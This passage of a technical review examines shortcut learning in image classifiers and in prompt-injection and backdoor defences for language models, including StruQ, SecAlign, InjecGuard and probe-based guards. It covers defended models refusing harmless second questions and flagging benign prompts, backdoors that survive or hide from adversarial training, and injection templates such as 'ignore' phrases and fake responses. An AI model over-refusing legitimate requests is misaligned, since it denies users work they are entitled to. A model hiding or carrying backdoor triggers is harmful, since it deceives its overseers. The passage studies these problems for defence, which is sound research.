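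The model probably relied on position even before the repair. The system part came first in every example of both training sets, so position perfectly predicted role before and after the repair. In Alavi's linear analysis, randomising one shortcut leaves the others with the same weights relative to each other and to the intended cue. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also have made the start of the text easy to recognise.

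However, position can't have decided the model's responses in the original swap test, because the model still followed the task instruction after the swap moved it to second place. Wording evidently outweighed position at that stage. Position could have had the same influence all along but decided the outcome only once wording no longer did.

Testers could easily run the missing comparison by inserting the same sentences for both versions of Llama, which scored 90 and 94 per cent on Gandalf Summarization before any insertion, and measuring how far each score fell. If the repaired model's score fell further, it might rely more on position than before. Or the repair might have stopped it from recognising the key instruction by its wording, which the unrepaired model could perhaps do even when several general sentences came first. Experiments on images can separate these two explanations, because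 researchers can set each cue individually.

### Backgrounds and objects in pictures of cars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two known shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95 per cent of the 8,000 training pictures. They are independent given the type of car, so both mislead in only 0.25 per cent of the pictures.

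Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Some of these methods use labels that identify the background or the object in each training picture. gDRO reweights the pictures and SUBG resamples them, so neither is strictly data augmentation, but both change how well a shortcut predicts the answer. Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls when a cue is misleading, and the table converts those falls into percentage accuracies.

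| Training | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| gDRO, background labels | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| gDRO, object labels | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| CF+F (targeted augmentation) | 96.8 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 77.4 |
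| CutMix (general augmentation) | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |

When SUBG used object labels, it almost eliminated errors caused by a misleading object, but accuracy with a misleading background fell from 82.3 to 32.9 per cent. Reducing reliance on the background made misleading objects more harmful. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole game, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others.

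The falls in accuracy do not show that reliance increased, because a repair can remove a cue that was compensating for another, as in the three-cue example. When the background was misleading, the ordinary model's accuracy was 82.3 per cent if the object helped and 28.4 per cent if the object misled too. A model that ignored objects but relied on the background as much as before should score between those figures. The models trained with object labels did, at 64.3 and 32.9 per cent. By the same reasoning, so did those trained with background labels, at 69.1 and 56.2 per cent. The loss of a compensating cue could therefore explain all four falls.

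Alavi's experiments with deep networks also support this explanation. In photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, randomising the background reduced accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, and randomising the watermark reduced accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. In a second experiment, the network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts. In 95 per cent of the significant falls in accuracy, the newly randomised shortcut had pointed to the right answer. Alavi predicted the size of the changes by subtracting that shortcut's measured effect on each picture, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes.

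Some pictures have both a misleading background and a misleading object. The model has no helpful shortcut to lose in these pictures, so a fall in accuracy means that it relies more on a shortcut or less on the car. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, reduced accuracy on them from 28.4 to 10.1 per cent. It also made misleading backgrounds more harmful and misleading objects less harmful, which suggests that it increased reliance on the background. But CutMix is a general-purpose augmentation that wasn't designed to remove either shortcut.

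CF+F, which alters the shortcut cues themselves, did much better. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 77.4 per cent when both cues were misleading, and fell by only 1.5 points when only the background was. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the test set had 500 pictures, in about 125 of which only the background was misleading. The fall amounts to about two pictures, so it is weak evidence that this augmentation amplified the background shortcut.

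Li and colleagues also studied natural shortcuts in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and models learn to associate it with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points and reduced its accuracy over all classes by 25.4 points. When a network was trained with augmentation that varied texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points. Li and colleagues explain that changing the texture leaves the watermark in place and may make it more prominent.

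This is a plausible way for a repair to strengthen another shortcut, but the measured effect is small. ImageNet has 50 test pictures of cartons, so a six-point change is three pictures. Over all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. Augmentation that varied the background also increased the effect on cartons to 36 points, but the loss over all classes fell slightly, to 25.0. In this study, CutMix and methods that reweight or resample the data had large effects, while augmentation aimed at a particular shortcut had much smaller ones.

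Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off on UrbanCars by addressing both shortcuts together. Their method trains a separate final layer on each type of augmentation, and another layer that estimates which type of change a picture contains. Accuracy was 94.6 per cent when only the background was misleading, 94.0 when only the object was, and 90.8 when both were. The method requires the developer to know every shortcut in advance, which was possible here because the researchers had built both into the dataset.

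A similar comparison could show whether Wang and colleagues' repair increased reliance on position. Testers would need prompts in which wording and position both mislead, for example where the user makes a familiar type of request and general advice comes before the system's key instruction. If the repaired model handled fewer of these correctly than the unrepaired one, the drop could not be due to losing a helpful cue, because both cues were misleading.

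### Adversarial training on planted backdoors

Augmentation can also leave a model with a narrower version of the same shortcut. Planted backdoors are useful for studying this because researchers know exactly which trigger the model has learned. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then act harmfully. According to the summary of the results in the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to find but did not eliminate it.

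Suppose the planted backdoor trigger is a phrase of three unusual words, and the model also misbehaves when it sees any two of them. An adversarial search finds some of the two-word versions but never the full phrase, and training pairs each version it found with a safe response. The model could fit these examples by behaving safely on every input, or by misbehaving only on the full phrase. Further searches that also miss the full phrase would find nothing in either case, so the attack success rate would be the same.

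The outcome depends on the search missing the trigger, because training could pair the full phrase with a safe response too if the search found it. Natural shortcuts may also be less prone to narrowing. Planting a backdoor involves rewarding the model for responding to one exact trigger, whereas a model that follows commands in web pages has no single phrase it must keep responding to. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that adversarial training can hide a behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in defences against prompt injection.

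### Whether removing a known backdoor removes unknown ones

A defender who knows the trigger can include it in the training data with the correct response. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies this case and defines success as the model answering a prompt that contains the trigger as though the trigger were absent. Real defenders seldom know the trigger, so other researchers have asked whether removing one backdoor also weakens others.

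In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words, in six language models from three families. The behaviours were switching to French or German, describing something positively or negatively, printing one of two fixed sentences, and writing only in capitals or only in lower case. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1 per cent of the samples and followed by the text's normal continuation. The other seven triggers did not appear in this training data.

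In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of the other types, with an average attack success rate close to 100 per cent. Training on ordinary text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so forgetting during further training does not explain the suppression.

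Bouger and colleagues also found transfer in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both.

To explain why some removals transfer, they compared the internal changes that each one produced:

CASD(i, j) = Σ_c | d_i(c) − d_j(c) |

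d_i(c) is the average change that removal i made to the activations of component c when the input contained a particular trigger. The sum covers all the model's attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, its two main kinds of component. A small distance means two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. Other backdoors usually lost their effect once this distance fell below a threshold. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in four models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

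These correlations are weaker evidence of a cause than they look. The reference for each backdoor is how the model's activations on text containing its trigger changed when training successfully removed that backdoor. Any other training that makes the model ignore the trigger will probably produce similar activations on the same text, regardless of why it works.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, that all eight triggers have the same form. A model may have learned to ignore any three rare words in the middle of a text, which would be a broad kind of blocking. This cannot be the full explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and mostly survived. But the experiments don't show whether removal would transfer to triggers with a different length, form or position. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation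 in LLMs* (2026) looks for a common internal mechanism across backdoors that differ in their triggers, behaviours and methods of insertion.

If such a mechanism exists, defenders could use it by planting a backdoor with a trigger they choose and then removing it, in the hope that the removal also disrupts an attacker's unknown backdoor. Bouger and colleagues propose this as a kind of vaccination, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) develops the same idea. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could respond by designing a backdoor whose removal requires very different internal changes.

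Alavi found no such transfer between shortcuts in images. In a version of the cats-and-dogs experiment with eight artificial shortcuts, randomising four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four pointed to the wrong animal. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and rose in none.

The training data probably explain much of the difference. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, the other triggers were absent during removal, so training did not reward the model for continuing to respond to them. In Alavi's, the four remaining shortcuts still predicted the right answer, so training kept rewarding their use. Wang and colleagues' swapped examples resemble Alavi's case because the system part still came first in all of them.

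## Cases where the look of an attack became the shortcut

Wang and colleagues kept attacks out of their training data. Developers more often train on attacks, which can teach the model a new cue. If the attacks usually come last, share certain words or come from particular datasets, those features predict which text to resist. If the model relies on them instead of the text's role or intent, it will also resist harmless text with the same features.

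Suppose half of the documents used to train a guard model contain an attack, and the word "override" appears in 30 per cent of the attacks and 1 per cent of the harmless documents. A training document with the word contains an attack about 97 per cent of the time. If only one in 1,000 documents contains an attack once the guard is in use, a document with the word is harmless about 97 per cent of the time. The word becomes a very poor cue because attacks are much rarer than in training, even though it is still as common in each kind of document.

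In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li and colleagues express the problem using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They expect a model to learn a surface feature φ(x) of the prompt x when

I( φ(x); z ) ≫ I( intent(x); z )

where z is the training label, "benign" or "attack". Taken literally, this can't happen if the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label and no other feature can be more informative. But a surface feature may be almost as informative as intent and much easier to learn. Li and colleagues add that the usual training data lack harmless examples that resemble attacks, so a model loses nothing in training by rejecting such text.

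### Two harmless questions in one prompt

Li and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Both defences fine-tune a model to follow the trusted instruction and ignore instructions in the data. They predate Meta-SecAlign and share some of its developers. Each prompt joined two unrelated, harmless questions from the same benchmark. The table gives the results in per cent for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

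| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7 | 2.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 29.9 | 19.1 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 30.8 | 3.8 |

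The refusal rate for the second question rose from 4 to 90 per cent for Llama-3 with StruQ, and from 2.3 to 89.6 per cent for Mistral with SecAlign. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the defended models refused 4 to 14 per cent of first questions and 34 to 74 per cent of second questions. When Li and colleagues put five MMLU questions in each prompt, Mistral with StruQ answered the second and later questions far less often than the first, while undefended Mistral answered all five at a steady rate.

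The undefended models may have had an easier test in the two-question experiment. According to the paper's appendix, they received each question by itself, although the main text says every model took both versions. If the appendix is right, the rise from 4 to 90 per cent combines the effects of the defence and of adding another question. Comparing the two questions within one prompt avoids this problem and shows almost as large a difference, 6 against 90 per cent for Llama-3 with StruQ.

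Li and colleagues also defined refusal broadly, counting any response from which they couldn't extract an answer, including empty and badly formatted ones. By this measure, undefended Mistral refused 24 per cent of the first GPQA questions, which probably has little to do with suspicion. A model that answered the first question and then stopped would also count as refusing the second.

Stopping early could be a side effect of the fine-tuning, because StruQ and SecAlign train on examples with one task and one response. The sharp drop from the second question onwards in the five-question test would also fit this explanation. Fine-tuning the same models on the same tasks without any attacks would help check it, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Its evidence that the defended models neglect later questions is therefore stronger than its evidence about the cause.

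### The role of the second question

The prompt for Llama-3 raises a further difficulty. The system part contained an instruction to answer both questions, and the user part contained the first question. The second question was under a separate "input" header, which almost certainly marks the part that these defences reserve for untrusted data. In the training example from Chen and colleagues, the untrusted part contains an unrelated question about yoga, and the desirable response ignores it. When the defended Llama-3 left the second question unanswered, it did something very close to what such training rewards.

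It was still a mistake, because the task in the trusted system prompt was to answer both questions. A model with good role separation would have treated the second question as material for that task. The result shows over-defence, but the cue was likely role as much as position, since the second question differed from the first in both. Putting both questions in the user part would separate the effect of position from that of role.

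The Mistral prompt had no such division. Both questions were in a single instruction block, with a request to answer them before and after. Mistral's refusal rates of 62.2 and 89.6 per cent are therefore better evidence that the defended models had learned to treat later text as suspect, as one would expect if SecAlign's original training data placed injections at the end of the input.

Li and colleagues also claim that the defended models generalise poorly to unfamiliar topics, with accuracy falling by up to 40 per cent. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they compared average accuracy on three benchmarks without separating familiar topics from unfamiliar ones. All but one of the defended models' averages match the results of the two-question test, so most of the measured loss probably comes from the missing second answers again.

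The figures in that comparison also need correcting. For Llama-3 with SecAlign, accuracy falls from 31.6 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 9.2 points, not the 3.1 printed in the preprint. The largest drop is 18.8 points, but the abstract Li and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026 still repeats the claim of 40 per cent.

### Words that are common in attacks

According to the same abstract, inserting a single trigger token increases false refusals by up to 50 per cent. That figure comes from external guard models, not the fine-tuned chat models. It also doesn't measure the effect of a single word, because the test prompts were the 113 in NotInject that contain three trigger words each.

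The table gives the guards' false-alarm rates, in per cent, on ordinary harmless prompts, the NotInject prompts, and the same NotInject prompts after Li and colleagues removed the trigger words.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
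| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The 50 per cent refers to the 49.4-point difference between LakeraGuard's first two rates. But the ordinary prompts came from other collections, so they differ from the NotInject prompts in more than the trigger words. The last two columns give better evidence that the trigger words cause false alarms, because the prompts are otherwise identical. Removing the words reduced the false-alarm rate by 0.9 to 30.1 points.

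Trigger words account for about three-quarters of the difference between ordinary and NotInject prompts for ProtectAI v2, but only about a fifth for LakeraGuard. With the trigger words removed, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7 per cent of the prompts, so something else about them must have caused those flags. Deepset flagged nearly all the prompts with or without the words, so the words could make little difference. Removing words can also leave an odd sentence behind, so this comparison may be a slightly inaccurate measure of their effect.

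LakeraGuard's result conflicts with an earlier one. *InjecGuard* reports that LakeraGuard correctly passed 87.6 per cent of all 339 NotInject prompts, which means 42 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 58.5 per cent on the three-word prompts alone would mean 66. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, and its provider may have changed it between the two tests, but the headline figure still comes from the guard whose results are least certain.

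For the fine-tuned chat models, Li and colleagues compared each defended model with the undefended one on the same NotInject prompts, and the change ranged from −2.65 to +12.39 points. These figures are not comparable with the 49.4 points for LakeraGuard, which is the difference between that guard's results on two sets of prompts.

Mistral with StruQ had the largest increase, from 3 to 17 of the 113 prompts. But its false alarms on ordinary prompts also rose, from 0.9 to 11.0 per cent, so it had become more likely to flag prompts in general. Llama-3 with SecAlign gives clearer evidence of sensitivity to trigger words. It flagged 18 of the NotInject prompts, compared with 8 for the undefended model, while its false alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 2.15 per cent to zero. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the NotInject prompts. Trigger words thus seem to affect some fine-tuned models,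 but the evidence is only a handful of prompts.

It also comes from an unusual task. Li and colleagues asked each chat model to adopt a "strong security mindset" and judge whether a prompt was an injection, rather than carry the prompt out, and counted a "yes" as a refusal. Such judgements depend heavily on how the request is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged between 0.5 and 18.9 per cent of harmless prompts across four versions of the request, and the rate was highest when the request cast the model as a security analyst. A model's answers in this role may not show how it would treat the same words while summarising a document.

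### Teaching a guard about harmless lookalikes

*InjecGuard* measured how changes in training data affected one guard. It first built NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing words that are more typical of attacks. To choose the words, it ranked them by frequency in attacks and in harmless text, and selected those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three reviewers removed unsuitable words, leaving 113. The language model then wrote harmless sentences that contained one, two or three of them.

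The researchers combined 20 public datasets for training. These contained few attacks in formats such as JSON, log files and web pages, so they generated 435 more across 17 formats. The full training set had 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 attacks. The table gives the guard's percentage accuracy on NotInject, ordinary harmless prompts and attacks after each change.

| Training data and method | NotInject | Ordinary harmless | Attacks |
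|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| 435 attacks added | 64.3 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| 435 attacks and 1,000 harmless lookalikes added, fine-tuned | 68.1 | 82.1 | 74.8 |
| 435 attacks and 1,000 harmless lookalikes added, retrained from scratch | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 harmless lookalikes added, retrained from scratch | 89.4 | 84.7 | 71.6 |

The 435 attacks made up less than 1 per cent of the training data. They helped the guard recognise attacks but caused it to misjudge about 37 more of the 339 NotInject prompts. Accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts also rose, so a developer who measured only that would have thought the guard had become less over-defensive. This is unusually direct evidence that adding attacks can strengthen a shortcut based on how attacks look, but it comes from a single comparison, and results may vary between training runs of the same model.

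To repair the guard, the developers first looked for the words it had learned to associate with attacks. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token the guard flagged was probably one of its triggers. The developers then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens and added the texts to the training data.

The repair raised accuracy on NotInject by 23 points when they retrained the guard from scratch, but by only 3.8 points when they fine-tuned the existing guard on the new data. A learned shortcut may be hard to remove with a small amount of further training, though longer fine-tuning might have achieved more. The retrained guard also detected slightly more attacks than the original. An existing method for reducing shortcuts raised accuracy on NotInject almost as much, to 86.7 per cent, but detection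 of attacks fell from 76.0 to 65.5 per cent.

Some of the improvement on NotInject is probably less general than it looks. The developers used the same language model and instructions to write both the NotInject sentences and the new training texts, so the test resembles an i.i.d. test of the repair. The gain of 4.4 points on ordinary harmless prompts, which came from other sources, is smaller but more informative. The search is also limited to single tokens that the guard flags as attacks, so it would miss a shortcut based on a phrase, a format or the position of a sentence.

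*InjecGuard* claims a lead of 30.8 per cent over the best existing guard. This is a relative improvement over the best open-source guard, with average accuracies of 83.5 and 63.8 per cent. The lead over the commercial LakeraGuard was only 6.3 percentage points. The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the guard and gives the lead as 30.4 per cent.

Over-defence may also persist in the repaired guard. The model card for *PIGuard onnx*, a user's converted copy on Hugging Face, recommends blocking a prompt only when the guard puts the probability of injection at 90 per cent or more, because the default threshold of 50 per cent blocks too much harmless text. This is one user's measurement, and a developer would have to repeat it on their own data. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) also trained a guard on context-aware examples. They report that it produces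 far fewer missed attacks and false alarms on their own datasets and generalises well to outside benchmarks.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A guard can also learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Researchers usually train guards on a pool of several datasets, some containing only attacks and others only harmless text. If every email in the pool comes from a harmless archive, the guard can learn to treat the email format as evidence that a prompt is harmless. This shortcut makes it more likely to miss an injection sent by email.

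*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much this inflates test results. Max Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, wrote it for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Workshop papers generally receive less scrutiny than main conference papers, and a security company may benefit from findings that existing guards are inadequate. But Fomin released the code, so others can check the results.

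Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The malicious prompts included prompt injections, jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones. The classifiers were probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Two datasets used the same task, so Fomin merged them for this evaluation.

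| Model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, tested dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

By these figures, the Llama-3.1-8B probe scored a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one about 0.4 per cent of the time in cross-validation. When the probe was tested on a dataset it had not been trained on, the error rate was about 8.8 per cent, or 22 times as high.

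Part of the fall may come from the way Fomin combined the scores. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and the same score may mean different things from different probes. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. AUCs calculated within each dataset avoid this problem, and they ranged from 0.994, an almost perfect ranking of the prompts, to 0.655, which is not much better than chance.

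Failures were also hard to predict from one model to the next. When InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in tool outputs, was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9 per cent of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious input fail to generalise.

To look for the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. The hope is that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Fomin then measured how much of its weight each feature kept when a dataset was absent from training:

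r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i. The minimum picks out the dataset whose absence matters most. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r_j is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the greatest weight, 28 per cent met this definition for Llama-3.1-8B and 44 per cent for Gemma-3-27B. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama's ranges from 14 per cent at 0.3 to 56 per cent at 0.7.

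It is safer to describe a feature with a low r_j as dependent on a dataset than as a shortcut, meaning an unintended cue. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool outputs, a feature that correctly recognises such attacks will lose weight when that dataset is missing. When Fomin removed all the dataset-dependent features from the Llama probe, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the removed features cause the gap.

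There is better evidence that the probes could identify datasets if that helped. A simple classifier using the same kind of features named the correct dataset for 96.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. But the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, overall performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the dataset directions improved detection on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but reduced it on InjecAgent by 34.4.

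Six other fixes also failed to close the gap. One was domain-adversarial training, which penalises a model for retaining information about which dataset an example came from. Others gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the categories of attack. The largest improvement was 0.7 points, from removing the dataset-dependent features for Gemma.

All seven repairs changed only how the probe used the existing examples. A developer could instead add harmless prompts in the style of each attack dataset and attacks in the style of each harmless one, so that style no longer predicted the label. The harmless lookalikes in *InjecGuard* did this for individual words. Leaving out whole datasets would test whether the same approach works for format and source, provided the added examples did not imitate the dataset left out.

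## Fine-tuning against templated prompt injections

A model cannot learn to tell injected instructions from legitimate ones by vocabulary if both come from the same collection. StruQ and SecAlign, the two defences whose models left many harmless second questions unanswered, rely on this by inserting one example's instruction into another example's data, following a few fixed templates. A model can still learn other cues, such as where the inserted text appears and whether it relates to the task.

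### How StruQ builds its training examples

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines a filter with fine-tuning. The filter marks the boundary between instruction and data with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that the model would read as one of them. Fine-tuning then has to teach the model to ignore imitations of these tokens.

The training data come from a public dataset in which each example has an instruction p, in some cases data d, and a response r. Half of the examples stay as they are. A quarter receive a plain injection, which is the instruction p′ and data d′ of another randomly chosen example:

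(p, d, r) → (p, d + p′ + d′, r)

The response is still r, so the model learns to carry out p and ignore p′. In the remaining quarter, a fake response and made-up delimiters precede p′, as though the model had already finished the first task. Examples without data also stay unchanged, so fewer than half of the final examples contain an attack.

Because StruQ's training uses the same kinds of instruction for legitimate instructions and injections, Chen and colleagues expect the model to attend to an instruction's position. In BIPIA, a defence by Yi and colleagues, the training injections come from a different source than the legitimate instructions. BIPIA training reduced the attack success rate of injections that tell the model to ignore its instructions. The rate fell from 39 to 5 per cent on BIPIA's own test set, but only from 67 to 54 per cent on StruQ's. This looks like blocking only the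 triggers seen in training, although BIPIA also lacks StruQ's filter and attack-free training examples.

### Four augmentations compared

To choose their templates, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on different kinds of added examples, with the filter and reserved tokens switched off. Utility is the share of answers that a judge model rated above those of a reference model. The other columns give the ASR in per cent for four of the six attacks tested. The remaining two attacks used control characters and rarely worked on any of the models.

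| Added examples | Utility | Plain injection | "Ignore" phrase | Fake response | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 6 | 12 | 29 | 41 |
| Plain injection | 66.0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| "Ignore" phrase | 64.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fake response | 66.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake delimiters | 60.3 | 4 | 14 | 43 | 70 |
| Plain injection and fake response | 66.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on plain injections alone protected the model against attacks with an "ignore" phrase, which those examples did not contain. Protection was weaker against fake responses and the combined attack, so it transferred only partly between templates. Training on plain injections and fake responses together reduced the attack success rate to zero on all six attacks. But every attack was designed to make the model print the same word and appeared at the end of the data, where the training injections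 had also appeared.

Training on the fake-delimiter examples did more harm than good. Chen and colleagues made these examples by replacing the prompt's real delimiters with invented ones and the response with a refusal. The model then refused some clean inputs, and three of the four attacks in the table succeeded more often than before. This is probably because none of the examples contained two competing instructions, so training never rewarded the model for following one and ignoring the other. The model learned to refuse when it saw unfamiliar delimiters, which doesn't help when an attack arrives inside a correctly formatted prompt.

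The complete StruQ system, including the filter, kept the success rate of every hand-written attack at 2 per cent or below. Automated searches that tailored the attack to each case succeeded much more often. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the injection, the attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time against Llama and 36 per cent against Mistral. GCG, a gradient-based search that uses the target model's parameters to find text that steers its answer, succeeded 58 per cent of the time against Llama and 56 per cent against Mistral.

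Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to injections that fit the task. Of the injections the language model wrote against StruQ, 68 per cent were closely related in meaning to the legitimate instruction. StruQ's training injections are nearly always off topic because they come from random other examples, so the model may have learned to ignore text partly because it is irrelevant. Injections written by hand on the task's topic, without any search, would test this more directly. The explanation fits GCG less well, because its output is mostly unreadable.

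### SecAlign's preference objective

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) keeps these templates but changes the training objective. It starts from a model that already follows instructions and uses only examples that have a data part. A plain injection follows the data in 90 per cent of them, and a fake response precedes the injected instruction in the other 10 per cent. The desirable response, y_w, answers the legitimate instruction, and the undesirable one, y_l, answers the injected instruction. Neither requires human labelling, because y_l is the correct response from the example that supplied the injection.

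StruQ's supervised fine-tuning minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x)

where x is the whole input. This loss does not depend directly on y_l. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the other. A language model can write an enormous number of different responses, so making y_w more probable may take little away from y_l in particular.

SecAlign instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference optimisation:

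L = −log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far training has moved the model towards y_w and away from y_l. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. When the bracket reaches 10, the odds of y_w over y_l have risen about 22,000-fold, but with SecAlign's β of 0.1 the loss is still 0.31. Training therefore keeps separating the two responses long after the model prefers the right one. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the undesirable response was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

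The new objective made searched attacks much less successful. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time against the undefended model, 45 per cent against StruQ and 8 per cent against SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89, 27 and 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues concluded that SecAlign generalises well to unknown attacks.

These gains do not show which cue the model uses. Every SecAlign training example contained an attack, and the instruction the model should ignore always came last in the input. A model could therefore push the loss towards zero by separating roles or by ignoring whatever instruction comes last. Both rules would also have scored well in the main tests, where Chen and colleagues put the injections at the end of the data because that position favours the attacker.

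### The end-position shortcut

The difference became visible in *Meta-SecAlign*, where Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in which a model has to use tools on a user's behalf. The undefended model completed 59.8 per cent of the tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2 per cent. None of AgentDojo's injections succeeded against the SecAlign version.

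In one task, a system prompt gives general rules for using the tools, and a user message asks the model to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment. Both messages are trusted, but a model trained only on injections at the end of the input returned an empty response because the user's request was the last instruction. When Chen and colleagues placed about half of the training injections before the data, the model correctly called the file-reading tool.

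The table compares the two ways of placing injections. All figures are percentages. WASP is the test of web navigation, and SEP is Zverev and colleagues' set of harmless extra requests.

| Measure | Undefended | Injections always last | Position varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, AgentDojo | 59.8 | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| Utility, WASP | 62.2 | 48.6 | 59.5 |
| Accuracy, GPQA Diamond | 50.0 | 38.9 | 48.0 |
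| ASR, AgentDojo | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| ASR, InjecAgent | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ASR, SEP | 99.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

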